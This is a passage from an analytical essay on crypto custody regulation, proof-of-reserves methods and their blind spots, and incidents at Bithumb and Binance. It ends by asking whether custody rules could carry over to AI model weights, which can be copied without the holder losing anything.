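Article 75 of MiCA also makes a custodian liable for coins or keys lost through an incident attributable to it, up to the coins' market value at the time of the loss. If it loses 10 ether worth €2,000 each, it owes the client at most €20,000, even if replacing them would cost €30,000 by the time it pays. It owes nothing if it can prove that the cause lay outside its service and operations, such as a fault in the blockchain. Putting the burden of proof on the custodian helps clients, who have little chance of finding out what happened inside the firm. However, a bankrupt custodian may be unable to pay.

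### Who gets paid first

If customers own the coins, the coins should stay out of the bankruptcy estate. Some laws instead create a pool of customer property that other creditors cannot touch until customers have received their shares of it. Suppose a failed broker has only 80 of the 100 coins it owes customers and also owes a bank $5 million. With a customer pool, every customer receives 80% of their coins before the bank receives any. The customers then join the bank as ordinary creditors for the missing 20%.

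Japan's Payment Services Act gives customers a similar right to be paid first, out of the segregated crypto and the exchange's matching reserve. FTX's Japanese subsidiary reopened withdrawals in February 2023, about two years before the parent's customers received their first payments. Japan's rules were only part of the reason, since the regulator had also quickly ordered the subsidiary to keep its assets in the country.

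Customers' priority in bankruptcy is worth little if almost no assets are left to distribute, so the duties to segregate and reconcile assets and protect keys matter long before a firm files.

### How American securities and futures law reached crypto

Since 1936, the US Commodity Exchange Act has required futures brokers to treat customers' money as belonging to the customers and to keep it separate from their own. Bankruptcy law gives those customers first claim on the segregated property. Despite the segregation rule, the futures broker MF Global used customers' money as it ran short of cash in October 2011. This left a shortfall of about $1.6 billion, though customers eventually recovered everything.

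Stockbrokers have a similar rule, Rule 15c3-3, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1972. Free Writings & Perspectives' *SEC Staff Statement on Broker-Dealer Custody* (2025) explains that a broker must promptly obtain and keep "physical possession or control" of customers' fully paid securities and excess margin securities. Margin is borrowing from the broker against one's shares. The broker may pledge those shares for its own borrowing, but only up to 140% of what the customer owes. If a customer has $300 of shares and owes $100, the broker may pledge $140 of the shares and must keep the other $160 in its possession or control. If the broker fails, a separate law, the Securities Investor Protection Act, provides a customer pool and up to $500,000 of coverage for each customer.

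Possession was easy to check when shares were paper certificates in a vault. In a joint statement in 2019, SEC staff and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, observed that a broker with the private key to a crypto asset might not be able to show that nobody else had a copy. The SEC responded in December 2020 with a nine-point framework for brokers that dealt only in crypto securities. Few firms used it, and its operational burdens deterred most others, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Clarifies Broker-Dealer Custody Rules for Crypto Assets*.

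SEC staff took a more flexible position on 17 December 2025. They would not object if an ordinary broker treated itself as possessing a crypto security, provided it could transfer the security on the blockchain and met several conditions. The broker must assess the blockchain beforehand and at intervals, plan for events such as a network failure or its own closure, and have procedures to keep exclusive control of the keys. A broker that knows of serious security problems with a blockchain should probably not hold securities there, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Provides Clarity on the Custody of Cryptoasset Securities* (2025).

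The statement did not solve the copying problem of 2019, because a broker still can't prove that no second key exists. The staff instead accept reasonable procedures for preventing one. The statement covers crypto securities, including tokenised shares and bonds, but not bitcoin. The SEC (2025) notes that a staff statement has no legal force and creates no new obligations.

### The SEC's plan for investment advisers

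The SEC's custody rule generally requires investment advisers to keep clients' funds and securities with a "qualified custodian". The *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), an industry white paper, lists the eligible institutions: insured banks, brokers, futures brokers and certain foreign financial institutions.

In 2023, the SEC proposed *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets*, which would have extended the custody rule for investment advisers to nearly all client assets, including crypto. Advisers would also have needed a written agreement with each custodian and assurances about how it protected the assets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

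In September 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed advisers and regulated funds to use state-chartered trust companies as crypto custodians. Before hiring a trust company, and every year afterwards, the adviser must have a reasonable basis to believe that the state has authorised the company to hold crypto (Dechert, 2025). The company must also keep clients' coins separate and must not lend or pledge them without the client's consent.

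On 1 October 2026 the SEC proposed putting this permission into formal rules. It also proposed letting advisers hold clients' crypto themselves when no qualified custodian is available, which can be the case for months after a new token appears. The proposal is not final, and *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports that the public was to have 60 days to comment after official publication.

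The SEC calls the second option "adviser self-custody", although crypto users normally use "self-custody" to mean that owners hold their own keys. Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a critical reading by an editor who owns bitcoin, sets out the conditions. The adviser must determine in writing, at the start and every quarter, that no qualified custodian is available. Two people must authorise each transaction, and each client's coins must be at addresses used for nobody else. An outside accountant must report on the adviser's internal controls. Clients would receive quarterly statements with their blockchain addresses, so they could check the balances themselves.

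Each client must also agree that Article 8 applies, with the adviser as the intermediary that holds the assets. A ruling against Strike in the Prime Trust lawsuit could therefore weaken this part of the plan.

The three regimes and the SEC's proposal compare as follows.

| | EU (MiCA) | New York | Japan | SEC proposal: advisers holding crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's right | Ownership, as national law defines it | Beneficial interest stays with the customer | Payment ahead of other creditors | Share of the assets under Article 8 |
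| Wallets | Apart from the firm's own | One per customer, or shared by customers only | Apart from the firm's own | Separate addresses for each client |
| Keys | Written policy to limit losses | General cybersecurity rules | At least 95% of crypto offline | Two people approve each transaction |
| Who may hold | Authorised firms | Licensed firms and trust companies | Registered exchanges | Adviser, if no qualified custodian is available |

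### The Clarity Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would give the United States more general rules. It would divide crypto oversight between the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, and create registration regimes for exchanges, brokers and dealers in "digital commodities", a category meant to include bitcoin. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* lists customer protection and asset segregation among its subjects. The version the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 borrows from futures law. It would require firms to treat customers' property as belonging to the customers, keep it separate from the firm's money and place it with a qualified custodian.

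The bill failed in a Senate vote on 15 September 2026, about two weeks before the SEC published its proposal. In mid-November its supporters were still trying to pass it. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis argued the text closed a token loophole that Democrats had objected to. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

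The GENIUS Act of July 2025 covers only stablecoins. It requires firms that hold stablecoins for customers to treat the coins as the customers' property, and generally puts customers ahead of the firm's other creditors. An American who leaves bitcoin on an exchange still depends mainly on state law and the exchange's contract for protection.

### How strict should the rules on custodians be?

The dispute over who may hold crypto is partly about whether the custodian should be independent of the adviser. An adviser that both picks the investments and holds the coins can steal them without involving anyone else, whereas an outside custodian can refuse a suspicious transfer. Bureaucracy Times points out that the SEC acknowledges a qualified custodian lowers the risk of misappropriation compared with adviser self-custody.

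Gensler argued that crypto trading platforms generally could not be relied on as qualified custodians, according to Unlock Blockchain. The case of Galois Capital, an investment adviser, supports him. The firm kept some of a fund's crypto on FTX and other platforms that were not qualified custodians, and the fund lost about half its assets when FTX collapsed. The SEC fined Galois $225,000 in 2024. Browder, Littman and Passalacqua (2024), in *SEC Custody Rule Creates Crypto Compliance Conundrum*, mention the case among the enforcement actions that drew industry complaints. Critics thought the SEC was applying old rules to a new kind of asset without working out how firms could comply.

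State trust companies divide opinion too. Morgan Lewis' *Crypto Custody Breakthrough* (2025) reports that SEC commissioner Hester Peirce welcomed the 2025 letter for clearing up a regulatory grey area, while fellow commissioner Caroline Crenshaw sharply criticised it. Prime Trust, a state trust company, is an awkward example for the letter's supporters. The yearly checks that advisers must now make might have exposed its poor records, but only if the adviser or an accountant had looked beyond the documents Prime supplied.

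The argument for looser rules starts from a shortage of custodians, whose services have not kept pace with demand, according to National Law Review's *SEC Staff Provides Guidance on Crypto Custody* (2025). The SEC contributed to the shortage. From 2022 until early 2025, it told firms in accounting guidance to record customers' crypto as a liability on their own balance sheets, which made custody expensive for banks. If only a few firms qualify as custodians, a hack or failure at one of them also affects more customers.

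According to Katten's *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*, Peirce objected to the 2023 proposal because she thought strict rules could move assets to less safe holders. For example, an adviser with a well-run vault might have to hand its clients' coins to a bank that has never handled crypto.

Whether she is right depends on what advisers would do under a strict rule. If they would use a competent bank, the rule protects clients. If they would leave the coins on an exchange, as Galois did, careful self-custody would probably be safer. They might also not buy the token at all, so clients would avoid the custody risk but miss the investment. The SEC could not estimate the dollar value of access to such investments. It estimates that the plan would cost about $4.06 billion over ten years, compared with roughly $1.5 million in benefits that it could express in dollars. The largest cost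 is adviser self-custody, at about $434,000 a year for each adviser.

The availability test is a weak point in the proposal because each adviser applies it to itself. An adviser that earns fees from investing in new tokens has a reason to conclude that no custodian will take them. The two people who approve each transaction may also work for the same boss, who could overrule them both.

The proposal bars the adviser from sharing key material with anyone outside the firm, including the client. The SEC considered having the client hold one share of the key and the adviser another, so that neither could move the coins alone. It rejected this because a client might lose a share, and the coins with it, or store it carelessly, and because waiting for the client's approval could slow down an adviser who trades often.

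Custodians already have a way to deal with a lost share. They can create three shares, any two of which can move the coins, and give one each to the client, the adviser and an independent company. A client who loses their share can recover the coins with help from the other two holders. The adviser and the company could still steal the coins together, but the adviser could no longer do it alone.

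## What does a proof of reserves show, and what does it miss?

Regulators require custodians to compare their ledgers with their wallets, but custodians do this in private. FTX's customers could not see that its ledger and wallets disagreed. Some exchanges now publish a proof of reserves, a check that they control at least as much of each coin as they say they owe customers. Kraken used one to report that it held $19 billion in bitcoin and ether, and Crypto.com used one to say that it fully backed its clients' assets, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector's Reserve Reports Can't Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023).

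In a complete proof of reserves, an exchange shows that it controls certain coins and commits to a figure for everything it owes customers.

### Showing control of the coins

Anyone can look up how many coins are at a blockchain address, so an exchange can start a proof of reserves by publishing its addresses. This doesn't show that the exchange can still move the coins. Prime Trust could have listed its 98f wallet in 2021 even though the company couldn't open it.

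The exchange therefore also has to use its keys. It can sign a message that someone else has chosen, such as a sentence containing the day's date. Anyone can check the signature against the address without learning the key. Or it can move a small, agreed amount at an agreed time. Prime would have failed either test for the 98f wallet, which would have exposed the loss.

A signature shows that someone with the key cooperated. That person might work for another company that is helping the exchange look richer than it is, and a thief might have a second copy of the key. If an outside custodian holds some of the coins, the exchange cannot sign for them, so customers depend on the custodian to confirm the balance.

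### Adding up the debts

Only the exchange has the full ledger, and publishing it would reveal every customer's balance. A Merkle sum tree, a tree of hashes that also adds up balances, lets the exchange commit to a total without publishing the ledger.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data that give the same string. Once an exchange publishes the hash of its ledger, it can't quietly change the ledger, because the hash would no longer match.

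Suppose an exchange owes Ana 5 coins, Ben 3, Chloe 2 and Dev 10. It creates an entry for each customer, containing their balance and a hash of their account number, balance and a random number. The random number prevents other people from guessing what was hashed. The exchange then combines Ana's and Ben's entries into one with a balance of 8 and a hash calculated from both customers' hashes and balances. It does the same for Chloe and Dev, and then combines the two pairs into a single entry called the root.

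```
                 Root: 20
               /          \
     Ana + Ben: 8      Chloe + Dev: 12
       /     \            /      \
    Ana: 5  Ben: 3   Chloe: 2   Dev: 10
```

The exchange publishes the root, which is one hash and the total of 20. To let Chloe check her entry, it sends her the random number for her account, Dev's hash and balance without his name, and the combined hash and balance for Ana and Ben. Chloe calculates her own hash from her account number, her balance of 2 and the random number. She combines it with Dev's to get the entry for their pair, with a balance of 12, and combines that with Ana and Ben's entry to get the root. If her result matches the published root, the total of 20 includes her 2 coins. The method also works for large exchanges, since checking an entry among a million customers takes only about 20 such steps.

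For the proof to be secure, everyone must see the same root. An exchange that showed one root to Ana, Ben and Chloe and another to Dev could prove a total of 10 to each group. The hash for a pair must also include the two balances separately, not just their sum. Otherwise, the exchange could tell Ana that Ben has 0 coins and tell Ben that Ana has 2. Each would calculate a sum of 5, and the exchange would have committed to 5 coins when it owed them 8.

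### Leaving a customer out

Now suppose the exchange has only 10 coins. It replaces Dev's entry with an empty one and publishes a root with a total of 10. Ana, Ben and Chloe check their entries and find them correct. The exchange signs for its 10 coins and reports that it has 100% of what it owes, although it has only half.

Only Dev can discover the omission, because the exchange can't give him data linking a balance of 10 to the published root. He also has to convince other people, and the exchange might say that he misread his balance or withdrew the coins last week. A balance statement with the exchange's digital signature would settle the dispute, but a screenshot might not.

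The chance that someone notices an omission depends on how many customers check. If each customer checks independently with probability p, the chance that none of k omitted customers checks is (1 − p)^k, so the exchange is caught with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of customers who check | 1 omitted | 10 omitted | 100 omitted | 500 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
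| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

An exchange that wanted to hide $1 billion of debt by omitting accounts of $1,000 would have to leave out a million customers, and would almost certainly get caught. It could hide the same amount by omitting ten customers with $100 million each. If 1% of customers check that their accounts were included, it would have about a 90% chance of not getting caught, but customers with $100 million probably check more often than that.

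The formula also assumes that the exchange omits customers at random. In practice it may know who has used its checking page before and who hasn't logged in for three years. If it omits only dormant accounts, p is close to zero for those customers, however many others check. Repeated proofs raise the chance of discovery only if different customers check each time. With ten omitted customers and a different 1% of customers checking each month, the chance rises from about 10% after one month to about 70% after a year.

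### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A plain Merkle sum tree leaks some information. Chloe learns that another customer has 10 coins, and if the tree keeps its order from month to month, she can watch that balance change.

A plain tree also allows negative balances. An exchange that owes 20 coins and has only 10 could invent a customer with a balance of −10, which would bring the total down to 10 without omitting anyone. Only real customers close to the invented one in the tree would see a negative number, and they might not check.

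A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The exchange uses it to prove, roughly, that it has a list of accounts that produces the published root, that no balance on the list is below zero, and that the balances add up to the stated total. Anyone can verify the proof, and no customer sees another's balance.

The rule against negative balances is directly relevant to FTX. In the earlier example, Alameda had withdrawn 40 of the customers' 100 coins. Adding up every balance in the ledger, including Alameda's negative 40, would give 60, which matches what was left in the wallets. Excluding Alameda's negative balance would give 100 and make the 40-coin shortfall obvious.

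An exchange that lends to customers can't ban negative entries, since a customer may legitimately owe one bitcoin and have $100,000 in the same account. It can prove that each customer's assets are worth more than their debts, but the proof depends on the prices it uses. FTX could have valued Alameda's FTT tokens at the market price and counted them as ample collateral.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't reveal whether an exchange has omitted customers. The proof covers only the list that the exchange supplied, so each customer still has to check whether they are on it.

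### What the proofs leave out

A proof of reserves can hide a shortfall even if it includes every customer. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 20 coins, has 10, and borrows another 10 from a trading firm the evening before the snapshot. It signs to show that it controls 20 coins, publishes an accurate customer tree, and returns the borrowed coins the next day. The tree doesn't show the loan because it includes only debts to customers.

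Other debts are missing from the proof for the same reason. An exchange that holds 20 coins against customer balances of 20 may also owe a bank $50 million that it can't repay. If the exchange goes bankrupt, the proof doesn't show whether the bank can claim the coins. Celsius could have published a flawless proof for its Earn accounts, and the coins would still have belonged to Celsius. A pledge also doesn't have to leave a trace on the blockchain, since a lender can take a claim on coins by contract while they stay in the exchange's wallet.

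A proof also describes a single moment. An exchange that passes at midnight can lend the coins out at one o'clock. Unannounced snapshots would make it harder for an exchange to borrow coins in time to pass, and if several exchanges took their snapshots at the same moment, they couldn't use the same coins in more than one proof. More frequent snapshots would shorten the time that missing coins can go unnoticed, but the exchange could still be insolvent between them.

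### Attestations and audits

Exchanges often hire an accountant to check their reserves. An attestation is an accountant's report on a specific claim, for example that an exchange had at least as much bitcoin as it owed customers at midnight on 31 October. An audit of a company's financial statements is broader. It covers all the company's assets and debts, including loans and dealings with related companies, and gives an opinion on whether the statements present its finances fairly.

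In March 2023, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, warned investors not to confuse proof of reserves reports with audits. *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) concludes that the reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance". The staff noted that the checks probably don't cover the exchange's liabilities, customers' legal rights or whether the exchange has borrowed the coins. The reports also provide no assurance about the exchange's internal controls, such as who can approve a withdrawal.

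The level of assurance also varies. An accountant may offer reasonable assurance, the level an audit aims for, or only limited assurance. In the weakest kind of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, the exchange's managers decide what the accountant will do, and the accountant reports the results without giving an opinion on whether the procedures were sufficient. For example, managers might ask an accountant to confirm the balances at five addresses, and the report would be accurate even if the exchange had pledged all the coins there as collateral.

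Not everyone who produces proof-of-reserves reports is an accountant, and the PCAOB does not inspect the work even when a registered audit firm does it. SEC staff say that whoever writes a report may not have to meet the independence rules that apply to auditors. The SEC's *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution* calls it a red flag if a company presents such a report as equal or superior to an audit.

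The regulators are right about the limits, but denying that a proof of reserves gives "any meaningful assurance" is too strong if the proof is well built. Such a proof lets customers check that their own balances are included in a public total, whereas an auditor normally tests a sample of accounts. An audit can also fail if managers lie to the auditors, as FTX's leaders allegedly did.

Many customers also have no audit to rely on, because private companies generally don't have to publish one. Without a reserve report, these customers may have no outside check at all. Accounting firms can also stop preparing the reports. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, hired the accounting firm Mazars in December 2022, and Mazars paused its work for all crypto clients within weeks, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*.

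### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

On 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb meant to pay a few hundred customers prizes totalling 620,000 won, roughly $400. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and Bithumb credited the customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion, as RTHK's *Crypto firm all thumbs in US$40b bitcoin blunder* (2026) reported. Bithumb had only about 42,000 bitcoin.

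This was possible because an exchange settles trades between its customers by changing numbers in its ledger. No coins moved on the blockchain. The Bank of Korea found that the employee could make the payment without a supervisor's approval, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*. Bithumb took 20 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to respond. Its fraud detection system did not work properly, and the company found the error only because an employee looked at a test account included in the promotion.

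By then customers had sold 1,788 of the bitcoin. The price on Bithumb fell from about 98 million won to 81 million, and other customers lost around 1 billion won (under $700,000) through panic selling and forced sales. Bithumb reversed the remaining 618,212 bitcoin in its ledger. It bought bitcoin on other exchanges to cover what customers had sold, and five days after the error it had not recovered 125 bitcoin from the recipients, according to BizHanKook's *The Ball Bithumb 'Wrongly' Set in Motion*.

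A proof covering only Bithumb's wallets would have looked normal throughout, because the error was entirely in the exchange's debts to customers. Customers' own checks wouldn't have helped much either, because they mainly catch balances that are too low. A customer wrongly credited with 2,000 bitcoin would have found the same balance in the tree as on their screen, and might not have wanted to report the error.

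The total would have revealed the error, because it would have exceeded 600,000 bitcoin against reserves of 42,000, but only if Bithumb had taken its snapshot during those 40 minutes. Bithumb compared its own ledger and wallets only once a day, and outside accountants checked Korean exchanges once a quarter. A proof published the following week would have shown nothing wrong.

Min Byung-duk, a member of the National Assembly, called for a "proof of liabilities", a technical check on whether an exchange owes more than it has. That comparison is the right one for this kind of error, but the check has to run constantly and be able to stop trading. Publishing the result for customers to read later would not have prevented the sales.

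The regulator chose something close to this. Its inspectors found that three of the five main exchanges compared their ledgers and wallets only every 24 hours, and that none was properly prepared to halt transactions automatically when the two disagreed. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) announced comparisons every five minutes, an automatic halt after a large mismatch, and monthly checks by accountants. Exchanges will also have to disclose how much of each coin their wallets hold and how much their ledgers record.

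Bithumb's competitor Upbit already made the comparison every five minutes. At Bithumb, a five-minute check with an automatic halt would probably have prevented many of the sales, though some customers might have sold before the first check. A limit on the payment would have worked better. Upbit pays promotions from dedicated accounts and sets the prizes aside in advance, according to Asia Business Daily's *How To Prevent a 'Second Bithumb Incident'*. This prevents an employee from paying out 620,000 bitcoin when the account holds only 620,000 won.

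### Binance's missing $6.3 billion

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion of crypto from Binance. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that US investigators attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. In its initial findings, published the day after the theft in *Security Incident Update*, Binance said the attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach part of its systems and submit unauthorised withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that a private key had leaked.

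If that is right, a proof of reserves on 28 October would have given no warning. Binance had the coins and the keys, so it could have signed for every wallet. The weakness was in how its systems approved withdrawals, one of the internal controls that the PCAOB's staff had said reserve reports don't cover.

Binance suspended withdrawals, promised to cover the losses and worked with other companies to freeze about $3 billion of the stolen coins. Freezing stops a thief from moving coins but doesn't return them to the exchange, so Binance had to buy replacements. By 31 October it had covered 90% of the loss and taken a new snapshot. Binance (2026) reported that it fully backed ten major tokens, including bitcoin and ether, and that the remaining 10% of the loss was in less widely traded tokens that were harder to buy.

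Customers could see from this that Binance again had enough bitcoin but might still be short of some smaller tokens. Until the zero-knowledge proof was ready, though, they had to trust Binance's own figures for what it owed. The proof takes 40 to 50 hours to compute, and Binance expected to finish it by 3 November.

Binance reopened withdrawals on 1 November without waiting for the proof. Customers soon withdrew $4.72 billion more than they deposited, about 3% of the assets on the platform, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026). Meeting these withdrawals was better evidence of Binance's ability to move its coins than a signature would be. However, FTX also met withdrawals until its coins ran out, so paying out 3% is little evidence that Binance held the other 97%.

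A few days later Binance widened the proof from ten tokens to 44, but customers again had to wait for the cryptographic part, this time for 50 to 60 hours (Daodu, 2026, *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins*). On 12 November Binance announced that it had replaced all the hacked coins. *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (Basis Desk, 2026), which summarises a report by Unchained, gives the reserve ratios shown the next day: 100.05% for bitcoin, 100.02% for ether and 104.34% for the dollar stablecoin USDT. The zero-knowledge proof for that snapshot was still unfinished.

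A reader can use the USDT figures in such a report to check whether Binance needed the coins held by outside custodians to cover what it owed customers. A surplus of 1.06 billion USDT at a ratio of 104.34% implies that Binance owed customers about 24.4 billion. Outside custodians held about 307 million of the reserves, and Binance couldn't sign for that portion itself. The surplus was more than three times that amount, so Binance would still have had enough USDT if those custodians had held none.

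The bitcoin ratio was much lower, with 5 spare coins for every 10,000 that Binance owed. Because an exchange can keep its own capital elsewhere, a low ratio needn't be alarming, but it is almost no guide to how large a loss the exchange could absorb. Binance could repay its customers because it had billions of dollars outside the customer pool. An exchange with the same ratio and no other money would have had to share the loss among its customers.

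Binance said that the replacement money came from its emergency fund, its corporate treasury and part of an insurance fund for futures trading. Daodu notes that Binance did not disclose how much came from each. If it had borrowed some of the money, the reserve ratios would have looked the same. Audited accounts could show whether it did, but Binance is a private company and doesn't publish its earnings. Its American competitor Coinbase is publicly traded, so it has to file financial reports with the SEC.

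By 3 December the emergency fund held about $500 million, half its target, and Brooks reports that its reduced size has raised questions about Binance's capital. Customers can see the decline by looking up the fund's bitcoin address, but the reserve ratios don't include the fund. Those ratios are back above 100%, even though Binance has less money to cover another theft.

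## What changes when the asset can be copied for free?

Binance could fully compensate its customers because bitcoins are interchangeable and it had the money to buy more. Buying a replacement would not help a lab whose weights have leaked, because its own copy works as well as before and the harm comes from someone else having a copy.

The keys to crypto wallets are also files that anyone can copy. What differs is what the copy lets a thief do.

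### Why copying a key does not copy the coin

Suppose Ana has 5 coins at a blockchain address and Ben secretly copies her key. Both now have the key, but there are still only 5 coins. If Ben sends them to his own address, the computers that maintain the blockchain record his payment and reject any later attempt by Ana to spend them. If Ana discovers the copying first, she can move the coins to a new address, where Ben's copied key can't spend them.

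The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *Digital assets* (2023) that copying a token's data does not copy what the token does in its network. Copying all of Bitcoin's software and records would create a separate network with separate coins, which nobody would have to accept as bitcoin.

Unlike crypto, model weights can be used without relying on a network's record of who owns them. A stolen copy runs on any machine with enough chips. A crypto holder can make a stolen key useless by moving the coins to a new address before the thief does, but a lab has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. Even if the lab trains a better model, the stolen one will keep working.

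The case against borrowing crypto custody rules for weights therefore runs as follows:

1. Custody checks on coins compare what a holder has with what it owes.
2. The comparison reveals misuse only if the misuse leaves the holder with less.
3. A holder that spends or lends a customer's coin has one coin fewer, because the blockchain lets only one party spend it.
4. A holder that copies a lab's weights still has the original, and no shared ledger stops the copy from working.
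5. A holder of weights can therefore pass the check, return everything it received, and still have betrayed the lab.

The third premise covers spending, lending and theft, but not every kind of misuse, since an exchange can pledge coins by contract without moving them. Anyone who thinks the crypto rules carry over to weights has to find cases where the fourth premise fails.

### Twenty missing coins and one extra copy

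Suppose an exchange owes ten customers 10 coins each and has only 80. If the customers share the 20-coin shortfall equally, each gets 8 coins. The exchange can cover the shortfall by buying 20 coins.

Suppose a cloud company runs a lab's model under a contract that allows three copies, one in each of three data centres. An engineer makes a fourth on a portable drive and sells it to a competitor. When the contract ends, the company returns one copy and deletes the other two, so the lab gets back everything it handed over, but the competitor still has the model. If the company also holds models for nine other labs, the theft doesn't stop it from returning a complete file to each of them.

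Losing 20 coins costs customers twice as much as losing 10, but the number of extra copies of model weights is a poor measure of harm. An extra copy that never leaves a locked data centre may harm nobody, but in a competitor's hands it could deprive the lab of much of the advantage it paid for in training. More copies on the competitor's machines would add little further harm.

An extra copy is also harder to find than a shortfall. If the exchange can sign for only 80 of the 100 coins it should hold, an auditor can see that 20 are missing. But an auditor who searches the cloud company's three data centres will find the three copies the contract allows and miss a fourth on a drive somewhere else. The company can prove that it has the file, but no signature can prove that nobody else does. Protected hardware may make extra copies harder to produce, but it can't reveal how many already exist.

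For some assets, such as an evaluator's only transcripts of its tests, the owner should still worry about too few copies. As with coins, an auditor can ask whether the holder still has the asset. But the owner can keep a backup of the transcripts at almost no cost, whereas an owner of coins can back up the key but not the coins.

### Runs, sharing and mixing

If an exchange holds 80 coins but owes ten customers 10 each, the first eight to withdraw get all their coins and the last two get nothing, so every customer has a reason to withdraw before the others. When a lab retrieves its weights from a cloud company, the other labs can still retrieve theirs. A lab may want to leave a careless company quickly, but it doesn't have to leave before the other labs do.

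Courts divide a failed exchange's coins in proportion to customers' claims because there aren't enough to cover them all. Part of a weights file would be of little use, but the file doesn't have to be divided, since each claimant can have a full copy. If a lab and its customer both claim a fine-tuned model, they will argue about who may use it and whether one can make the other stop using it.

Mixing customers' assets also matters less with model weights. Prime Trust's customers couldn't show which coins in a shared wallet were theirs, but two labs' weights on the same disk are still different files, and a hash identifies each one. Separate storage remains useful, mainly because it limits who can reach and copy the files.

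Training data can be an exception. A contractor that merges three customers' chemistry problems into one set, without recording where each came from, faces much the same problem as Prime. Training a model on the merged set makes separation harder still, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one customer's examples from the weights.

### Why a leak has no refund

Binance's two remedies, freezing stolen coins and buying replacements, don't work for leaked weights. A court can order a competitor to delete its copy, but the judge can't be sure the competitor has no other copies, and an anonymous thief will ignore the order.

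A lab whose weights leak can still seek compensation. But the EU's crypto rules cap a custodian's liability for lost coins at their market value, and the lab still has its weights. A contract for holding weights would need a different measure of damages, such as what whoever obtained the weights saved on training, or a sum the parties agreed beforehand.

*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that holds models for its customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began telling customers the next day and said it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at one of its cloud suppliers to get into its development machines. On 10 November, Fireworks disclosed that intruders had accessed some customers'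 datasets and incomplete model weights.

Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges, isolated the affected systems and hired outside investigators. These steps make another intrusion harder, but they can't retrieve anything the attackers copied. A check that every customer's files were still in place would presumably have found nothing wrong.

### Exclusive control in American law

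American commercial law also distinguishes assets that only one party can hold from assets that many can hold at once. Article 12, a recent addition to the Uniform Commercial Code, covers "controllable electronic records", a category meant for crypto and similar assets. Most states have enacted it, and New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026 (Saffos, Seale and colleagues, *Private Credit 2026*).

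An electronic record falls under Article 12 only if someone can have control of it, as the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) specifies. The test for control is in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026). A person must have:

- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record;
- the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so;
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else;
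- a ready way to identify themselves as the person with these powers.

A bitcoin passes the test because its owner can keep or spend it, nobody without the key can, and the key also identifies the owner. Spending the coin also ends the owner's power over it, which is essential because a transfer "must divest the transferor of the power to use" the record (Shadid, 2025, *Corporate and Commercial FLASHPOINTS June 2025*).

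An ordinary weights file almost certainly fails this test, because a lab that sells the file to another company still has a working copy. The lab can promise to delete that copy, but the buyer can't verify that it did.

In other respects the test is less strict than "exclusive" suggests. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to LD 91* (2024) reprints the official comments on Article 12, which explain that a person with the powers to exclude others and transfer control doesn't have to prove that nobody else has them, because the law presumes so. This lets courts avoid the problem that troubled American securities regulators, which was that a broker couldn't prove there was no second key. People can also share control. If four people have keys and any three must approve a payment, all four have control. A lab and a cloud company might argue that they share control of the weights, but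 they would still have to explain how either could transfer the file without keeping it.

Copying also changes what happens after a theft. Shadid gives the example of a hacker who steals a bitcoin and sells it to someone who pays for it in good faith and without knowing of the owner's claim. Under Article 12 the buyer keeps the bitcoin, although critics dispute whether the drafting achieves this. The law has to choose between two innocent people because only one of them can have the coin. If the hacker sells stolen weights instead, the lab and the buyer can both run the model. A court then has to decide whether the buyer must stop, under trade secret law and perhaps copyright.

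### Rivalrous things in English law

English lawyers reach a similar result through rivalry. A thing is rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily interferes with someone else's. The Court of Appeal endorsed this idea in *Tulip Trading*, a 2023 bitcoin case, reasoning that a coin is rivalrous because its holder can't spend it twice.

The Law Commission distinguishes rivalry, where one person's use of a thing prevents others from using it in the same way at the same time, from the ability to keep people out. A password keeps strangers out of a spreadsheet, but anyone who gets in can copy it without affecting the owner's version. The Commission therefore concluded that digital files are generally not property, but left open the possibility that someone could design one that is.

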